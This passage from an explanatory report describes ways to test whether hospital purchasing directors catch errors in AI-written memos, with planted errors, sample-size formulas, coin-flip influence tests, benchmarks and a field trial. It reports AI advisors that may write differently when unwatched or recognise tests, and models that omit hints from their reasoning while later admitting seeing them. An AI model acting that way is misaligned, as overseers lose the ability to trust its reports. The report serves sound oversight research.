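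Even so, the players caught about two-thirds of the threats, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. A game about spotting threats probably puts people on guard, and planted errors should be rare so that they don't do the same. A director who handles 10,000 memos a year, 5% of them wrong, receives 500 wrong ones. Planting one a month would add only 12 a year.

### How many signers the test needs

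Suppose the hospital hopes that a new format will raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 25%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, with one planted error per person, is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.136, p₂ = 0.25 and p̄ = 0.193, n is about 187 signers per group, or 374 in total. Detecting a rise to only 20% would require about 535 per group.

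Few hospitals have that many purchasing directors. Planting several errors per person helps, but less than it might seem, because a careless signer tends to miss all of them. If each person gets m errors and the results for one person have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed is roughly

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

With six errors each and a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, the test needs about 78 signers per group.

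### Deceiving the signers

Planting errors deceives signers about their own work, so the hospital should ask for their consent at the start of the year. It can tell them that a few memos will contain planted errors without saying which ones. This warning may make everyone more careful, so the measured catch rates could be higher than in an ordinary year. The comparison between formats should be less affected, since both groups get the same warning.

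Managers should see results only for whole groups, or signers will reasonably suspect that the hospital is looking for someone to discipline. Separate software should insert the errors, because a director would find it hard to trust an advisor that sometimes lies when told to. Telling signers immediately what they missed is fairer and may teach them something, but it would change how they read the remaining memos. A reasonable compromise is to explain everything at the end, unless someone asks earlier about a particular memo.

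### Letting a coin choose the recommendation

Planted errors can't measure influence over choices that have no wrong answer. For those, the hospital can adapt the coin-flip experiment on analysts. The finance committee first picks purchases for which it would accept either of two options. A coin then decides which option each signer's memo recommends, and the advisor argues for it under the same rules as the analysts' agent. The memo's influence is

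P(signer chooses A | memo favours A) − P(signer chooses A | memo favours B)

A director who ignores the memos scores zero, and one who approves them all unread scores 100. The analysts scored 72. A high score can therefore come from persuasion or from not reading, and the hospital needs another group to tell which. If signers who see only the recommendation score 60 and those who also see the reasons score 75, the reasons probably account for the extra 15 points.

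The same test can show whether a different format weakens the memo's influence. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers suggest having agents present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first. But a director who ignores an excellent advisor also scores zero, so a lower score isn't always better. The hospital should adopt a less influential format only if it doesn't lead signers to reject more good advice.

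A test can also check whether signers contradict themselves. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured how often analysts recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. The agent's position increased that rate by 23 percentage points, though this could be chance (p = 0.110). A director who puts the chance of withdrawal at 30% and then signs for three years would be doing much the same.

### Giving the advisor the same file with different readers

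A paired-prompt test examines the advisor rather than the signer, and checks whether it writes differently when it expects nobody to read its memo. Developers give it the same file three times, once with a note that the director reads every memo in full, once with a note that the director approves memos without opening them, and once with no mention of the reader. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains that the last version is necessary because telling a model that nobody is watching is different from telling it nothing about an observer. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses a similar design with AI agents in a debate, changing only what their standing instructions say about who is observing them.

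The facts, the main risk, the stated confidence, the recommendation and the preselected option should stay the same in all three versions. The advisor may check more when it expects no reader, and those checks could turn up new facts that justify changing the memo. Developers can therefore run the test in two rounds. In the first, they supply all the evidence, allow no further checks and compare the memos. In the second, they let the advisor use its tools, and they count how many checks it makes.

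A model's output also varies from run to run, so each version needs several runs. Suppose two runs with identical prompts recommend different contracts 4% of the time, and two runs whose prompts describe different readers do so 9% of the time. The description of the reader probably accounts for the extra five percentage points.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the advisor behaves consistently. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models mention hints that researchers have slipped into their questions. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of ordinary trials and 21.8% of trials in which their reasoning was openly monitored (p = 0.38). With about 1,900 trials per condition, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.7. Developers should decide beforehand how large a difference they will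 tolerate, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

The same experiment is a reason to compare the memos instead of relying on the advisor's explanation. When researchers asked afterwards, models in the ordinary trials confirmed 99.4% of the time that they had seen the hint, although they had usually left it out of their reasoning.

The effect of hints that the reader is busy should be tested separately. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often AI assistants told a user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. This happened in at most 3% of answers when the assistants had neutral information about the user, in 3% to 38% when they had a stored preference for short answers, and in 15% to 55% when the user explicitly asked them to keep things simple. An advisor that learns its director has three minutes per memo might likewise leave out the risk of withdrawal.

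### What HumanAgencyBench measures

Some published tests partly address this question. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 models on how well they support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future through deliberate action. For each of six dimensions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 user messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and chose a varied 500 from those. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

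| Dimension | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a user's unusual values | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 30.5% |
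| Maintain social boundaries | Declines a close personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall, averaging 60.7% on deferring important decisions, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's. But they did worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%, while Meta's did best at 56.2%. Newer models have replaced these, so the rankings may no longer hold. The highest score for asking clarifying questions, 66.9% for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, including a word limit.

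To check the automated marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, o3's agreement with their average score was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was lower, at 0.32.

The benchmark shows how a model replies to one message, but nobody has to act on the reply, so it can't show whether a hurried signer would decide better. The misinformation test is probably the most relevant to purchasing, because an advisor that overlooks a false statement in a message might also overlook an outdated price in a file. The test of deferring decisions is poorly suited to purchasing. The typical reply expressed doubt and then recommended an option, which loses points on that test but is roughly what the hospital wants from the pump memo.

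### What the reliance studies measure

The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did involve people making decisions. Ten measured overreliance or underreliance. Another ten also considered what people thought before they saw the advice, using two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
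- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

These measures can distinguish a director who corrects a mistake because of the memo from one who already agreed with it. The other two experiments looked at whether the technology's influence on people was helpful or harmful.

Researchers need each participant's first answer to calculate the two relative measures, and in 20 of the 22 experiments participants were asked for one before they saw the advice. But answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about a director who opens a finished memo and clicks "approve", because that director may never form a first answer.

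The participants also differed from the director. They were novices in 20 of the experiments, and nearly half of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies measure single interactions, which can't show how reliance changes over months. They also found no agreed set of measures, which makes it hard to compare results across formats.

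### Testers, dropouts and simulated readers

Paid testers lose nothing if they approve a bad contract, and they may drop out if a format is tedious. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) compared several ways of using an AI to answer questions. When people could choose whether to consult it, the median time was 7 minutes 20 seconds and 83% finished attentively. When they had to send it a message first, the median was almost ten minutes and 70% finished attentively. When the AI also encouraged reflection instead of giving answers, that fell to 65%. A slow format can look better than it is if impatient people leave, so researchers should count everyone they assigned to a format, including those who gave up or went back to the old one.

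Testing a recommendation on a simulated director could greatly exaggerate the benefit of moving a risk to the first line or changing the default, because AI models may react to such changes much more strongly than people do. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which several models accepted a preselected option 99% to 100% of the time, much more often than people did. When the suggestions were random, people's acceptance fell from 35% early in the game to 25% later, while some models' fell to between 7% and 13%. The MIT Media Lab tested 17 AI shopping agents in more than 80,000 experiments and also found them far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings, nudges and the order of options.

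Before using simulated readers to choose a format, developers should check that these readers rank several formats in the same order as people do and miss similar errors. The tests should also use facts the simulated readers can't already know. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial briefs, used company filings published after the models' training data ended. The paper acknowledges that its results are not direct evidence about people.

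An advisor may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Telling it "Nobody will read this memo" might reveal the test, so developers could instead put an ordinary approval log in the file, showing two hundred approvals in a row. They can then vary other details to see which ones change the advisor's behaviour. *Prism* automates this kind of work by having AI agents propose changes to a test, run each version and compare the results.

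### A field trial over six months

A field trial would test formats on real signers for long enough that the novelty wears off. The trial proposed here would compare the hospital's current memo with one that opens with the main doubt and asks for any fact that only the signer might know. It would need about 156 signers, assuming one planted error a month for six months and the correlation assumed earlier, so several hospitals would have to take part.

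The researchers should publish their plan before the first signer starts. They should randomly assign each signer, rather than each memo, to a format, because a director who learns to look for the main risk in one format would probably look for it in the other. Everyone would use the current memo format for the first month so that the researchers could compare the groups before the six-month test began.

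A panel of purchasing experts would then review 500 real memos from each group, without knowing the format or what the signer decided. If 5% are wrong, each group would have about 25 real errors. This is too few for a precise comparison, but enough to show whether signers miss real errors about as often as planted ones.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What would count against the new format |
|---|---|---|
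| Catch rate | Planted errors | No rise, or a rise that disappears by the last two months |
| Good advice rejected | Real memos the panel judges right | More than one extra point for each 1.9-point rise in the catch rate |
| Minutes spent | Software log, checked by watching a few volunteers | Less time for other important memos |
| Value per memo | The panel's estimate in dollars, minus the signer's time | No improvement over the current memo |
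| Knowledge of the main risk | One question the next day, with the file closed | Signers can't name it more often than before |

The 1.9 is the break-even ratio given earlier for an advisor that is right 95% of the time. The panel's judgments also show what would have happened if every memo had taken effect, so the comparison with the advisor alone needs no extra signers. For the comparison with the signer alone, each director could receive a few files a month without a memo.

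If the catch rate rose from 13.6% to 25% and signers rejected no more good advice, the new format would be worth $570 per memo, using the earlier values and before subtracting the cost of any extra reading time. The researchers should check real outcomes again a year later, when the hospitals will know whether suppliers withdrew products or raised prices. A hospital with only five purchasing directors can't detect such an improvement alone, but it can run the paired-prompt test, which needs no signers.
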